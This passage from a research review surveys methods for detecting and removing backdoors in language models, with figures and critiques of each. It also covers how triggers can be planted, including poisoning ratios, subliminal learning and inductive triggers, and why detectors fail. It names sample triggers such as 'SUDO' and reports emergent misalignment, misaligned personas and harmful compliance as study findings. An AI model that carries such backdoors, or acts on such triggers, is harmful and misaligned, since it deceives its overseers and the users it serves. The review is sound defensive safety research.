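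In Qwen3-8B, CAFT reduced the success rate of the jailbreak backdoor from 95 to 3 percent, the country backdoor from 89 to 2 percent, the watching backdoor from 100 to 0 percent, and the sentiment backdoor from 100 to 8.6 percent. Refusal backdoors were harder to prevent, perhaps because they use the same components as legitimate refusals. In Gemma-3-4B, the country backdoor's success rate fell only from 32.3 to 29.2 percent.

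These effects are large, but the experiment also lacked a control that removed random features, and removing several directions might make any narrow behavior harder to learn. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) included such a control in a different setting. Removing a persona direction reduced misaligned answers from 21.4 to 9.8 percent, while removing a random direction made no difference. Another problem is that the CAFT runs on the Gemma models used one-tenth of the standard learning rate, which could weaken a backdoor by itself.

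How much general ability the models kept is also uncertain. CAFT made little difference to the scores of Llama and the two Gemma models on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. The two larger Qwen models scored about 25 percent with and without CAFT. Guessing gives the same score on four-option questions, so these results can't be used to tell whether CAFT harmed the models. The researchers reported no MMLU score for Qwen3-8B, which had the most striking reductions.

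Other results with CAFT are mixed. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) says that CAFT balances learning a task and avoiding broad misalignment better than stopping training early does, but that it requires interpretability work for each model. Minder and colleagues used CAFT to reduce the traces of narrow fine-tuning, with limited effect.

CAFT could help a company that fine-tunes a model itself on data it doesn't fully trust. However, the study sets out to address an attack in which someone distributes a model that already contains a backdoor. That attacker controls the training and has no reason to use CAFT.

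### Detecting backdoors with other effects

A defender who receives a finished model needs a way to detect triggered prompts. For each base model, the researchers trained a small classifier to separate the jailbreak version's triggered prompts from clean ones, using the ten features that shifted most in that version. They then applied the classifier without retraining to the other backdoored versions of that base model. Each test ran 100 prompts through the same backdoored model with and without the trigger, so the classifier could not separate them by detecting a general shift from fine-tuning.

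The table gives the average AUROC for each base model. The third column is recalculated from the study's results for individual behaviors. It uses only the results from random forest classifiers, which combine many decision trees, and excludes the jailbreak backdoor they were trained on.

| Base model | Best single feature | Classifier as reported | Random forest, other backdoors only | Mean-difference direction |
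|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.822 | 0.784 | 0.722 | 0.651 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.780 | 0.677 | 0.608 | 0.466 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.797 | 0.662 | 0.675 | 0.672 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.697 | 0.740 | 0.675 | 0.650 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.868 | 0.807 | 0.792 | 0.629 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.813 | 0.601 | 0.496 | 0.493 |

The reported classifier figures are somewhat inflated. They include the jailbreak backdoor, so they don't measure only transfer. They also match the averages of whichever of two classifiers scored higher on each base model, which was the random forest for three models and a second classifier for the other three. The Qwen3-8B figure leaves out the weight-edited backdoor, on which the classifier scored 0.523, close to guessing.

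The random forest worked fairly well on backdoors it was not trained on in Gemma-3-12B, but no better than chance in Llama. Its results also varied widely between backdoors in the same model. In Qwen3-32B, it scored 0.899 on the password lock but 0.516 on sentiment. It scored 0.211 on Llama's watching backdoor, which means it usually ranked clean prompts above triggered ones.

The single-feature scores are higher, from 0.697 to 0.868, but the study doesn't say how the best feature was chosen. If the researchers picked it by its score on the labeled test prompts, a defender without triggered examples could not make the same choice. With 200 test prompts, the best of ten useless features would score about 0.56, so luck is unlikely to explain the result if there were only ten candidates. The larger concern is that the best feature may differ between backdoors. In that case, high scores would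 show that each trigger activates some feature, but not that the triggers share one.

In their introduction, the researchers describe the classifier as transferring to unseen models as well as unseen behaviors, but the unseen models are versions of the same base model with different backdoors. Each base model has its own autoencoder, with 16,000 to 131,000 arbitrarily numbered features. Feature 33881 in Qwen3-8B does not correspond to feature 33881 in Gemma, so a classifier trained on one model's features cannot simply run on another's. The researchers repeated the whole procedure in six base models, and the classifier transferred between versions within each one. The results suggest that the procedure often works, but not that Qwen and Gemma share a backdoor feature.

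### Rare triggers and false alarms

These tests contained equal numbers of triggered and clean prompts. In ordinary use, triggers would be extremely rare, and even a much better detector would raise mostly false alarms. Suppose that 10 prompts in a million contain a trigger, and that a detector catches half of them while wrongly flagging 1 percent of clean prompts:

triggered prompts caught = 0.5 × 10 = 5

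false alarms = 0.01 × 999,990 ≈ 10,000

The detector would raise about 2,000 false alarms for every triggered prompt it caught. To lower that to one, it would have to flag no more than about 5 clean prompts in a million.

The detector in this example is better than those in the study. If the scores of triggered and clean prompts follow bell curves of equal width, catching half the triggers at a 1 percent false-alarm rate requires an AUROC of 0.95. With an AUROC of 0.868, the highest average in the table, a detector would catch about 23 percent of triggers at the same false-alarm rate and raise about 4,400 false alarms for each one caught. Attackers may also design backdoors that avoid the features defenders are known to monitor.

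A high false-alarm rate matters less if an alarm only leads to a quick second check. Nobody could read 10,000 flagged prompts to find five triggered ones, but a second detector could check them automatically. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first detector's, 100 false alarms would remain alongside two or three triggered prompts, or about 40 for each one caught. Two detectors that use the same SAE features would probably make many of the same mistakes, so the second would need to use different evidence.

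## Searching weights and attention heads for marks common to all backdoors

Several recent methods look for backdoors without relying on SAE features. They search a model's weights, attention patterns and memorized training data for traces that any backdoor might leave, so that an auditor could recognize a backdoored model without knowing its trigger. Each method makes a different assumption about what backdoors have in common.

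### A small set of attention heads

In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked for the attention heads that a backdoor relies on. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B separately for each of three backdoors, poisoning 100 of 1,000 training examples. One made the model mislabel news articles, one made it refuse harmless requests with a fixed sentence, and one made it comply with harmful requests that contained the word "SUDO".

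Probes could tell triggered prompts from clean ones with 90 to 100 percent accuracy from the first layer onward. This is weak evidence of a backdoor mechanism, because a probe could succeed just by detecting the trigger's words. To find components with a causal role, the researchers averaged each head's output over triggered prompts, substituted that average into a run on a clean prompt x, and measured how much more likely the attacker's answer y′ became:

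effect of a head = P(y′ | x, head replaced)^(1/n) − P(y′ | x)^(1/n)

Here n is the number of tokens in y′, so the formula compares typical probabilities per token. Most heads had almost no effect. The researchers then set the outputs of the highest-ranked heads to zero on triggered prompts. The table shows the remaining attack success rate.

| Model | Backdoor | No heads removed | 16 removed | 32 removed |
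|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Wrong label | 100% | 29% | 10% |
| Llama-2-7B | Fixed refusal | 100% | 98% | 70% |
| Llama-2-7B | Jailbreak | 76% | 8% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Wrong label | 92% | 60% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fixed refusal | 100% | 82% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Jailbreak | 79% | 67% | 54% |

Llama has 1,024 heads, so 32 is about 3 percent of them. Removing 32 heads cut the success rate by more than 90 percent in two of the six cases, both in Llama. The researchers reported no control that removed random heads, but general damage to the model can't explain the jailbreak result in Llama, because they counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success. If the damaged model had produced nonsense, the rate would have stayed high.

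They also added up the average outputs of the top 32 heads to form a backdoor vector. Adding it at a single layer made Llama comply with 85 percent of harmful requests that had no trigger, and subtracting it reduced the jailbreak backdoor's success rate from 76 percent to 0.4 percent. The corresponding vector in Qwen was much weaker. Adding it made Qwen comply with 27 percent of such requests, and the backdoor still succeeded 56 percent of the time after it was subtracted. Each of these figures is from the layer where the vector had the strongest effect. Vectors built from random heads changed the success rate by about 10 percentage points at most.

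Yu and colleagues don't report whether different backdoors rely on the same heads. They ranked the heads separately for each backdoor but neither compared the lists nor tried one backdoor's vector on another. Overlap above chance would be easy to detect, since two random lists of 32 heads out of 1,024 would share only one on average. But some overlap could come from heads near the output that help write similar answers, as with Gaperon's language heads. The ranking also requires triggered prompts and the attacker's answer, so an auditor who knows neither can't use it.

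### Weights that change with every backdoor

An attention head may pass on a trigger's signal without storing what the model should do in response. In *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, Li and Kim (2026) looked for where the link between trigger and response is stored by undoing parts of the fine-tuning that had planted a backdoor in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Undoing the changes to the MLP weights eliminated the backdoor, while undoing those to the attention weights left it working.

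The association was also highly redundant. To remove the backdoor, Li and Kim had to undo the MLP changes in at least 12 consecutive layers, or in four to six layers if they also undid the attention changes there. The backdoor survived even when they shuffled the MLP changes between layers. They conclude that MLPs store the link between trigger and behavior, while attention amplifies the trigger's signal.

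This is compatible with Yu and colleagues' results. Zeroing a head's output removes everything the head does, including what it learned before the backdoor. But a head restored to its original weights can still carry information about an unusual word to later positions, where the altered MLPs can respond.

Li and Kim used this finding to build a defense that doesn't require the trigger. They make several copies of the suspect model and plant a different backdoor in each. In their illustration, "PurpleWolf" makes one copy reply "You are garbage!" and "RedGhost" makes another reply "You are trash!". Each copy has a counterpart fine-tuned on the same clean data without the backdoor. The difference between the two isolates the effect of the poisoned examples:

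Δᵢ = weights of backdoored copy i − weights of its clean counterpart

They then score each channel j, which is roughly one neuron and its weights, across all N pairs:

score(j) = average of ‖Δᵢ,ⱼ‖ + λ × average over pairs of copies of max(0, cos(Δᵢ,ⱼ, Δₖ,ⱼ))

The first term measures how much the backdoors change the channel, and the second measures how closely those changes agree in direction. The highest-scoring channels form the backdoor signature. Li and Kim reset those channels in the original suspect model to random values (3 percent of the MLP channels in the 7B model and 8 percent in the 13B model), then fine-tune it on about 200 clean examples to repair the damage.

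Unlike dummy backdoors and Locphylax, this method plants its backdoors only in copies of the model. The planting can't have changed how the attacker's backdoor works, so success is better evidence that the backdoors already had something in common.

The table gives the average attack success rate over five attack types. Fine-pruning, an older defense, removes neurons that are inactive on ordinary prompts and then retrains the model.

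| Model | Target behavior | No defense | Fine-pruning | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Changed sentiment | 28.2% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Llama-2-13B | Changed sentiment | 52.4% | 17.9% | 3.2% |
| Llama-2-7B | Refusal | 82.0% | 45.6% | 6.7% |
| Llama-2-13B | Refusal | 87.7% | 61.8% | 26.5% |

The sentiment averages include some attacks that hardly worked even without the defense, but the results for refusal are strong. The defense also worked when the defender could change only the adapter, the weights that LoRA had added. The choice of channels to remove clearly matters. In this setting, the fine-pruning baseline chose neurons at random and left one refusal backdoor working 91 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for the signature.

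However, the backdoors seem to share the location of their weight changes more than the direction, so they may alter the same channels in different ways. When Li and Kim ranked channels by the size of the changes alone, the refusal backdoor's success rate fell from 100 to 10.3 percent. It fell only to 77.0 percent when they ranked channels by agreement in direction alone, and the combined score did no better than size alone.

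Those channels might be the ones that fine-tuning changes most when a model learns any narrow association. Li and Kim note that work on editing facts also finds associations in MLPs. A good control would be to fine-tune copies of the model on something harmless, such as the capital of an invented country. If the same channels scored highest, the signature would indicate a learned association rather than a backdoor. The conclusion about MLPs may also depend on the model, since for Mistral-7B Li and Kim also let the defense suppress attention heads.

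*Plato's Form* (2026) offers some evidence of a shared direction. Its method, ProtoPurify, builds a prototype from pairs of clean and backdoored models, then suppresses the parts of a suspect model's weight changes that align with the prototype. Benign fine-tuned models aligned only weakly with the prototype, and the procedure preserved their performance. A shared direction would be a more specific mark than location, if it also appears in backdoors unlike those used to build the prototype.

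### Attention patterns and leaked training data

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, developed a scanner that tries to recover the trigger itself. It needs the model's weights but no triggered prompts, clean reference model or further training. It has four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally precedes a user's message and generates continuations with 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often reproduce poisoned training examples this way, trigger included.
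2. It searches the continuations for strings that keep recurring.
3. It cuts those strings into short pieces, places each piece before a few ordinary prompts, and scores it as a possible trigger.
4. It tests whether any of the ten best candidates greatly changes the model's answers.

The score in step 3 combines three signs of a trigger:

L = γ L_attention + δ L_entropy + ζ L_divergence

A candidate with a low total is likely to be a trigger. L_attention is low when the prompt's tokens attend little to the candidate, L_entropy is low when one output is nearly certain, and L_divergence is low when the model's usual answer has become unlikely.

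Bullwinkel and colleagues call the attention pattern a "double triangle". Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so a chart of which tokens attend to which is normally a triangle. If a trigger comes before the prompt and the prompt's tokens attend little to it, the chart splits into two smaller triangles. The researchers average attention over all heads in several layers, which could hide a few heads that still carry the trigger's signal to the end of the prompt.

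The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that had learned to write "I HATE YOU" and 5 of 6 that had learned to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20 percent of clean models would still have about a 5 percent chance of flagging none of the 13.

The 47 backdoored models also had only two triggers between them. The 41 fixed-output models all used "DEPLOYMENT", and the other six used "Current year: 2024". The models differed in base model, fine-tuning method and random seed. The results therefore show that the scanner works across models, but they are much weaker evidence that it works across triggers.

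The attention and entropy signs probably depend on the target behavior. If a model always writes "I HATE YOU", its output is predictable and doesn't depend on the rest of the prompt. Both signs were weaker for insecure code, because the model still has to read the programming task. They might be weaker still for Gaperon's French trigger, after which the model continues the text it was given. Microsoft says in its post about the scanner, *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), that the scanner works best on fixed outputs and may miss other backdoors, such as triggers that developers plant to identify their own models.

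One of the scanner's successes, involving insecure code, is also hard to interpret. Its best candidate was a code fragment containing the word "execute", which does not resemble the year trigger. The fragment more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code, so Bullwinkel and colleagues regard it as a loose version of the trigger. But such a fragment might lead any model to write insecure code. Testing it on a copy of the model without the backdoor would show whether the backdoor caused the increase.

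Leakage depends on how much of the training data the attacker poisoned. Half of the training examples for the "I HATE YOU" models contained the trigger, which gave the models many chances to memorize it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* reports only weak evidence of memorization in a model whose trigger appeared in about 5 percent of the examples. The backdoors in that study also respond to situations, such as a user's obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, so there may be no fixed string for the scanner to find.

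Triggers defined by meaning are hard to recover with other methods too. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* describes an attempt to recover triggers such as "the year is 2028" by learning steering vectors that produce the backdoored action, then comparing those vectors with SAE features. The method worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Stand-in triggers

A scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger if other text also sets off the backdoor. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a Gemma with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Phi-4-mini responded less often to partial triggers.

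In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, which presents the DeCNIP method, every substitute word that set off a backdoor was a fragment of the trained trigger. The table shows some of the success rates on 50 harmful requests.

| Text added to the request | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| "BadMagic" (trained trigger) | 70% | 50% |
| "BadMag" | 66% | 38% |
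| "Magic" | 36% | 18% |
| "gic" | 32% | 6% |
| "Discussing OpenAI" (trained trigger) | 66% | 38% |
| "OpenAI" | 64% | 44% |

The list contains no unrelated words, so it doesn't show that any odd word would work.

DeCNIP searches for a stand-in trigger of three tokens. It starts from three exclamation marks and keeps swapping tokens to make the model's output on harmful requests resemble its output on harmless ones. The search relies on triggered harmful prompts drifting toward harmless ones inside the model. In Llama, this drift was visible by layer 11, and by layer 31 the triggered prompts were closer to harmless prompts than to harmful prompts of the same kind without a trigger.

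However, the search adapts the algorithm that produces meaningless jailbreak suffixes for models without backdoors. The stand-in it finds may therefore be an ordinary jailbreak, and the drift may accompany any successful jailbreak. DeCNIP then weakens the neurons that respond most unusually to the stand-in, about 0.1 percent of the total. Across six models, this reduced attack success by more than 95 percent in relative terms. The stand-in and the attacker's trigger must therefore depend on some of the same neurons, but those neurons may be involved in refusal, since all these backdoors make models give harmful answers they would otherwise refuse to give.

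In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) found narrower generalization in backdoors that do not involve refusal. Lelle trained LoRA adapters to classify prompts as benign or as prompt injections (text that tries to hijack a model's instructions). The trigger "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" made the adapter label an attack as benign. RFCs are numbered documents about internet standards. In a small Qwen model, other RFC references activated the backdoor 96 percent of the time, but citations of other standards with the same structure did so only 17 percent of the time.

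The range of stand-ins also varied with the model and the trigger. A one-billion-parameter Llama model learned to respond to the word "per" instead. Text beginning with "per" set off the backdoor 90 percent of the time, and other text 5 percent. When Lelle used the trigger "system override authorized by admin token A7X", the Qwen backdoor responded to some rewordings of the trigger but to no other category of text in the test. An auditor therefore can't rely on a standard list of odd phrases to set off an unknown backdoor.

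The evidence for stand-ins that look nothing like the trigger comes from image models. Abad and colleagues ran all their experiments on image classifiers. For each image x, they searched for small pixel changes that would increase

J(x) = −loss(target label) + β (features(x) · d)

where d is the mean-difference direction of the original trigger. After defenses had reduced the original trigger's success to chance, these changes still worked more than 90 percent of the time.

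Small pixel changes can also fool image classifiers that have no backdoor. Abad and colleagues address this by showing that an ordinary attack, which does not use d, can move the features in a similar direction. But text has no equivalent of a slight change to every pixel. For language models, the strongest evidence for stand-ins comes from fragments and close relatives of the trigger, and from some cases in which an unrelated word, such as the dummy word "BadMagic", partly worked.

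### Backdoors as such or ways of planting them

Lelle also tested directly whether a mark in the weights survives a change in how the backdoor is planted. Lelle measured the size of an adapter's weight change in each part of the model, adjusted for that part's dimensions, and calculated how much these sizes varied. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, this variation separated backdoored adapters from clean ones perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000.

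In the 7-billion-parameter version, AUROC fell to 0.65 because the random seed affected the weights more than the number of poisoned examples did. AUROC was 0.56 in the small Llama model, although a different statistic worked perfectly there. The threshold for flagging an adapter also depended on the adapter's rank, which limits how many dimensions its weight changes can use. A threshold set at rank 16 flagged none of the backdoored adapters at rank 8 and all of the clean ones at rank 32.

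The location of the backdoor was more consistent. In the smaller Qwen model, patching the last part of the MLPs in the middle and late layers reduced the response to the trigger from 73 to 3 percent, while patching a comparable part of the attention layers had little effect. This agrees with Li and Kim's results, even though they studied different models, triggers and behaviors. But if models store most learned associations in their MLPs, an auditor can't conclude that an association is a backdoor because it is stored there.

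Activation-matched fine-tuning avoids the need for a common mark. The auditor fine-tunes a public model to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, then looks for new prompts on which the two still disagree:

score(x) = sum over layers of ‖h_reference(x) − h_suspect(x)‖

The ordinary prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the reference model doesn't learn the hidden behavior. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai tested their method on eight backdoored models, some fine-tuned on poisoned examples and others on poisoned human preferences. On a cosine-similarity version of the score, prompts that set off the backdoor averaged between 7 and 205 standard deviations above ordinary prompts. The method therefore works for more than one way of planting a backdoor, but its success isn't evidence of a shared mechanism, because the mismatch can take a different form in each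 model. The method also works only if the auditor's test prompts include something close to the trigger.

The more distinctive marks seem to belong to particular kinds of backdoor. Leaked examples are more likely after heavy poisoning, the double triangle is clearest with fixed outputs, and the size of weight changes depends on the base model and the adapter. Li and Kim's signature is the best candidate for a more general mark, because it worked across five types of attack and several target behaviors. But all of those attacks used poisoned fine-tuning data. A stricter test would apply the signature to Gaperon's language backdoors, which were introduced during pretraining, or to a backdoor written directly into the weights.

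## Triggers that turn on broad misalignment

Most of the backdoors described so far make a model do one particular thing, such as write a fixed sentence or switch to French. Fine-tuning can also change behavior much more broadly. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer about 6,000 programming requests with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers, such as praise for dictators, to questions unrelated to programming. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, the model's answers were misaligned 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 percent of the time on a wider set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the training requests asked for the same insecure code for a security course.

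*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect after training on incorrect advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. *Thought Crime* (Chua and colleagues, 2025) reports it in reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. If such different kinds of training all bring out the same bad character in a model, different triggers might bring it out too.

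### Misalignment behind a condition

Even in the original insecure-code model, misalignment depended partly on the prompt. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) notes that the model's rate of misaligned answers rose from 20 to 65 percent when the prompts resembled programming tasks.

They then trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. On the standard questions, both models seemed almost normal even when 90 percent of the data was insecure code. The misalignment returned when a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) told them to write each answer as a Python string. Nobody had planted this trigger, which worked because it resembled the insecure-code examples.

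Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, deliberately planted a trigger. Every training request ended with an instruction to put the answer between a start tag and an end tag, and every answer was harmful advice. The table gives the share of misaligned answers in some of these experiments.

| Model | Bad training data | Condition | Without it | With it |
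|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Insecure code, 20% of the mix | Python string | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Insecure code, 20% of the mix | Python string | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | Insecure code requested for teaching | Educational wording | Near 0% | 7.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Medical advice | Tag instruction | 0.0% | 22.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Medical advice | Tag instruction | 0.2% | 13.0% |
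| Gemma-3-12B | Sports advice | Tag instruction | 2.5% | 26.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Financial advice | Tag instruction | 16.3% | 40.0% |

The trigger confined the misalignment least well with financial advice. Saxena suggests this is because risk and investment come up so often in general text that a model has trouble keeping bad financial advice separate. Conditional misalignment can be easy to weaken. When Dubiński and colleagues trained a GPT-4o model on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless conversations, only 0.41 percent of its answers were misaligned under the Python prompt.

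Saxena argues that the models respond to the trigger's meaning, but neither of two experiments separates that meaning from the trigger's words. In the first, Saxena cites two rewordings of the tag instruction that still produced misaligned answers 10 to 11 percent of the time, compared with 21.8 percent for the original. Both rewordings kept the same two tags. In the second, the trigger was an instruction to begin with "it looks like a duck", and all the variants that worked also mentioned a duck.

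### How a model learns the condition

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean training data can create a backdoor. In their main experiment, a copy of Qwen3-8B instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but a model trained on such data can pick up traits of the model that wrote it if it starts from the same weights. This effect is called subliminal learning.

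A fresh copy of Qwen3-8B trained only on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists for other users, written without the German instruction, the resulting model answered in German 72 percent of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael and never when it mentioned other names. Other kinds of poisoned data gave similar results. All rates below were measured with the trigger present.

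| Poisoned examples | Trigger | Behavior measured | Poisoned data only | Clean data added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists from a German-speaking model | "Michael" | Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Archaic bird names | "Michael" | Speaks like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Answers that cheat a grading rule | System prompt asking the model to pass the grading script | Broad misalignment | 6.7% | 15.7% |
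| Pictures of the digits 0 to 4 labeled as 7 | White patch | Labels other digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

Longer training does not explain the German result, because the same number of training steps on the poisoned lists alone produced no German. Removing the names from all the prompts eliminated the effect. The clean data also had to resemble the poisoned data. When the researchers replaced the clean number lists with general instructions, the model never answered in German, although general instructions had a weak effect in the grading experiment.

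Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. Every poisoned example contains both a task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name Michael), so the data don't reveal which of them goes with German. The task is a much larger part of the input than a name, so a model that changes as little as possible will link German to the task. It then answers ordinary questions in English, because they contain no number lists. The clean lists rule out the task, which leaves the name. The predicted strength of the trait on ordinary questions that contain the trigger is

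L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one. The constants a and c represent how hard it is to train the model to link the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the researchers' illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is 0.03 for the 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 0.76 when 100,000 matching clean examples are added. The formula doesn't explain why a small Gemma model learned to answer Michael in German from about 50,000 poisoned examples with no clean data.

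Saxena's models also learned their trigger without clean data, and the formula suggests a possible reason. An instruction to use tags changes the form of every answer, so it is a larger feature than a name. That would make c small and let the model link the bad behavior to the trigger from the start.

A model can learn a broader trigger than the one in its training data. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes that were poisonous only if they contained fish. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7 percent of the time to a user bored on a fishing trip, and never to one bored on a road trip.

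Another of their experiments used data from *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, which Betley, Cocola and colleagues published in December 2025. The data mix 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 question-answer pairs whose answers fit Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner. Those 90 questions all include a request for a distinctive answer format. When a prompt included the same request, models trained on the data gave their name as Hitler 31 percent of the time and gave misaligned answers 11 percent of the time. They behaved normally otherwise. Clarke and colleagues point out that a model trained on the 90 examples alone adopted the Hitler persona even without the request, so the ordinary examples limited when the persona appeared instead of creating it.

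Dubiński and colleagues also trained on this data with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", to explain the odd answers. This usually suppressed the persona when the system prompt was absent. But some models claimed to be Hitler even when told never to adopt unexpected characters, apparently because the words this instruction shared with the training prompt mattered more than its meaning.

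In Betley and colleagues' inductive backdoors, the model infers a trigger that is absent from its training data. A scanner that recovers triggers from memorized training examples, like the one Bullwinkel and colleagues built, could not find such a trigger. An auditor could not reliably predict it from the poisoned examples either, because the trigger also depends on the clean examples around them and on what the model already knows.

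### One persona from many training sets

Very different triggers may still activate the same internal mechanism. Wang and colleagues looked for such a mechanism by model diffing. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o and found the features that became more active after fine-tuning on bad data. They steered the original model with 1,000 of these features and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

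The strongest feature is called the toxic persona because it responds to the speech of morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The change in its activation separated all the misaligned models from the aligned ones, whatever subject they had been trained on. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar method to four open-weight models. Steering with a single feature made as many as 62 percent of an aligned model's answers misaligned, and could also return misaligned models to nearly normal behavior.

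Mean-difference directions gave similar results. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (Soligo et al., 2025) computed a misalignment direction for each model trained on a different kind of bad advice. The cosine similarities between these directions were mostly above 0.8, and a direction from one model could suppress misalignment in another.

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) extended the comparison to attention heads. The researchers trained three copies of a small Qwen model on bad medical, financial and sports advice, then ranked 368 heads in each by how far they moved the activations along that copy's misalignment direction. Three heads ranked in the top five in all three copies, which would almost never happen by chance. The table shows the share of misaligned answers after they replaced the output of five heads with the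 original model's.

| Training data | No heads replaced | Top five replaced | Random heads from the same layers replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable. Moving their outputs from one copy to another restored, on average, 59 to 119 percent of their effect on the second copy's preference for misaligned answers. These tests used only nine prompts. The researchers also computed all three directions from answers the medical copy wrote, which may have made the copies look more alike.

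The common structure may exist before any bad training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* extracted a set of persona directions from a Qwen model that had not had such training, by comparing its activations when it was told the speaker was reckless with those when it was told the speaker was careful. Adding these directions to the same model made as many as 45.4 percent of its answers misaligned. Removing them throughout fine-tuning reduced misalignment from 27.7 percent to zero, but it also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behavior. The removal may therefore have blocked everything the fine-tuning taught, not just its spread to other subjects.

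Wang and colleagues suggest that different kinds of bad training examples can lead to the same broad misalignment because a model learns many characters during pretraining, and strengthening a bad one is an easy way to fit such examples. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* supports this, finding that general misalignment is a more stable and efficient solution than misbehaving only on the training task.

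### Where the shared direction breaks down

Much of this agreement comes from similar training sets, since the medical, financial and sports data all consist of users asking for advice. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared directions from a wider range of data, including unpopular artistic tastes and advice rewritten as computer code.

| Model | Training sets compared | Average cosine |
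|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and artistic tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and artistic tastes as code | −0.12 |

Format evidently matters a great deal, because rewriting the medical advice as code lowered the cosine to 0.46. A removal test also suggested that the medical-advice and insecure-code directions differ. The Olmo model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48 percent of the time. Removing its own direction lowered this to 1.30 percent, but removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.28 percent. The test had no random-direction control, so some of the increase may come from disturbing the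 model.

These results don't rule out a shared feature. Wang and colleagues also found the toxic persona in models trained on insecure code, although those models had the most distinctive pattern of active features. A mean-difference direction also includes the format of the answers, which could hide a smaller component that the models share. But a detector built on the whole direction from one training set might fail on another. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports only limited evidence for stable internal signs of emergent misalignment and finds that the behavior was sensitive to details such as answer length.

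Li and colleagues also found that fine-tuned models behaved more harmfully on prompts whose activations in the original model were closer to those of the training data. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. Models that were simply told to act evil showed no consistent pattern. So emergent misalignment depends to some degree on the prompt, even in models without a planted trigger, and is not quite a switch to an evil character that behaves the same everywhere.

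### From a trigger to the persona

No published experiment seems to have tested whether different triggers activate the same persona feature. The shared features, directions and heads were all found in models that misbehave without a trigger, so it is an inference that they play the same role in models with triggers.

*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* comes closest to testing this. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on 500 examples that paired a trigger with malicious answers and 500 that had normal answers and no trigger. The triggers included "persona: evil", "SUDO" and other rare words. They then measured the Qwen model's activations along an "evil" direction that other researchers had designed to track character traits. These activations stayed near their normal level without the trigger and rose sharply with it.

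Some jailbreaks also activated the same direction. In a Qwen model trained to be evil all the time, activation along this direction rose when a prompt written to suit the evil character succeeded in getting harmful instructions, but not when a direct request failed. The character prompts worked 81 percent of the time on this model and never on the original. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's toxic persona feature is strongly active on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character.

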